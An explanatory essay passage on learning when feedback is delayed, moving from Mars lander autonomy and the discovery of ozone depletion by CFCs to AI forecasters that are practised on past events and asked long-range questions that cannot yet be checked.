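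Delay can be just as serious. A landing on Mars takes about seven minutes, and a radio signal to Earth can take longer than that. Engineers therefore put the sensors and the computer on the lander, so that it can correct its own course. But moving the computer closer doesn't help when a consequence takes decades to appear.

Chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, had such a consequence. Manufacturers began using them around 1930. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out from chemistry that the gases would damage the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported severe losses over Antarctica. This early warning was valuable, so prediction can be most useful where feedback is slow. But Molina and Rowland had expected a gradual loss, and nobody had predicted the hole over Antarctica, which depends on reactions on the surface of polar clouds.

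AI developers can partly make up for slow feedback by testing their systems on past events. As the Hindustan Times describes, they give an AI only the information available at an earlier date, compare its forecast with what happened, then change its instructions and try again. This can provide years of practice in a short time, but only on kinds of events that have already happened.

Long-range questions about something new remain hard to learn from. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test in which an AI took five minutes to estimate a 7 per cent chance that respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. Nobody can check the outcome until then, and the AI's answer included the caveat that the country doesn't track colds well enough to measure such a drop reliably.
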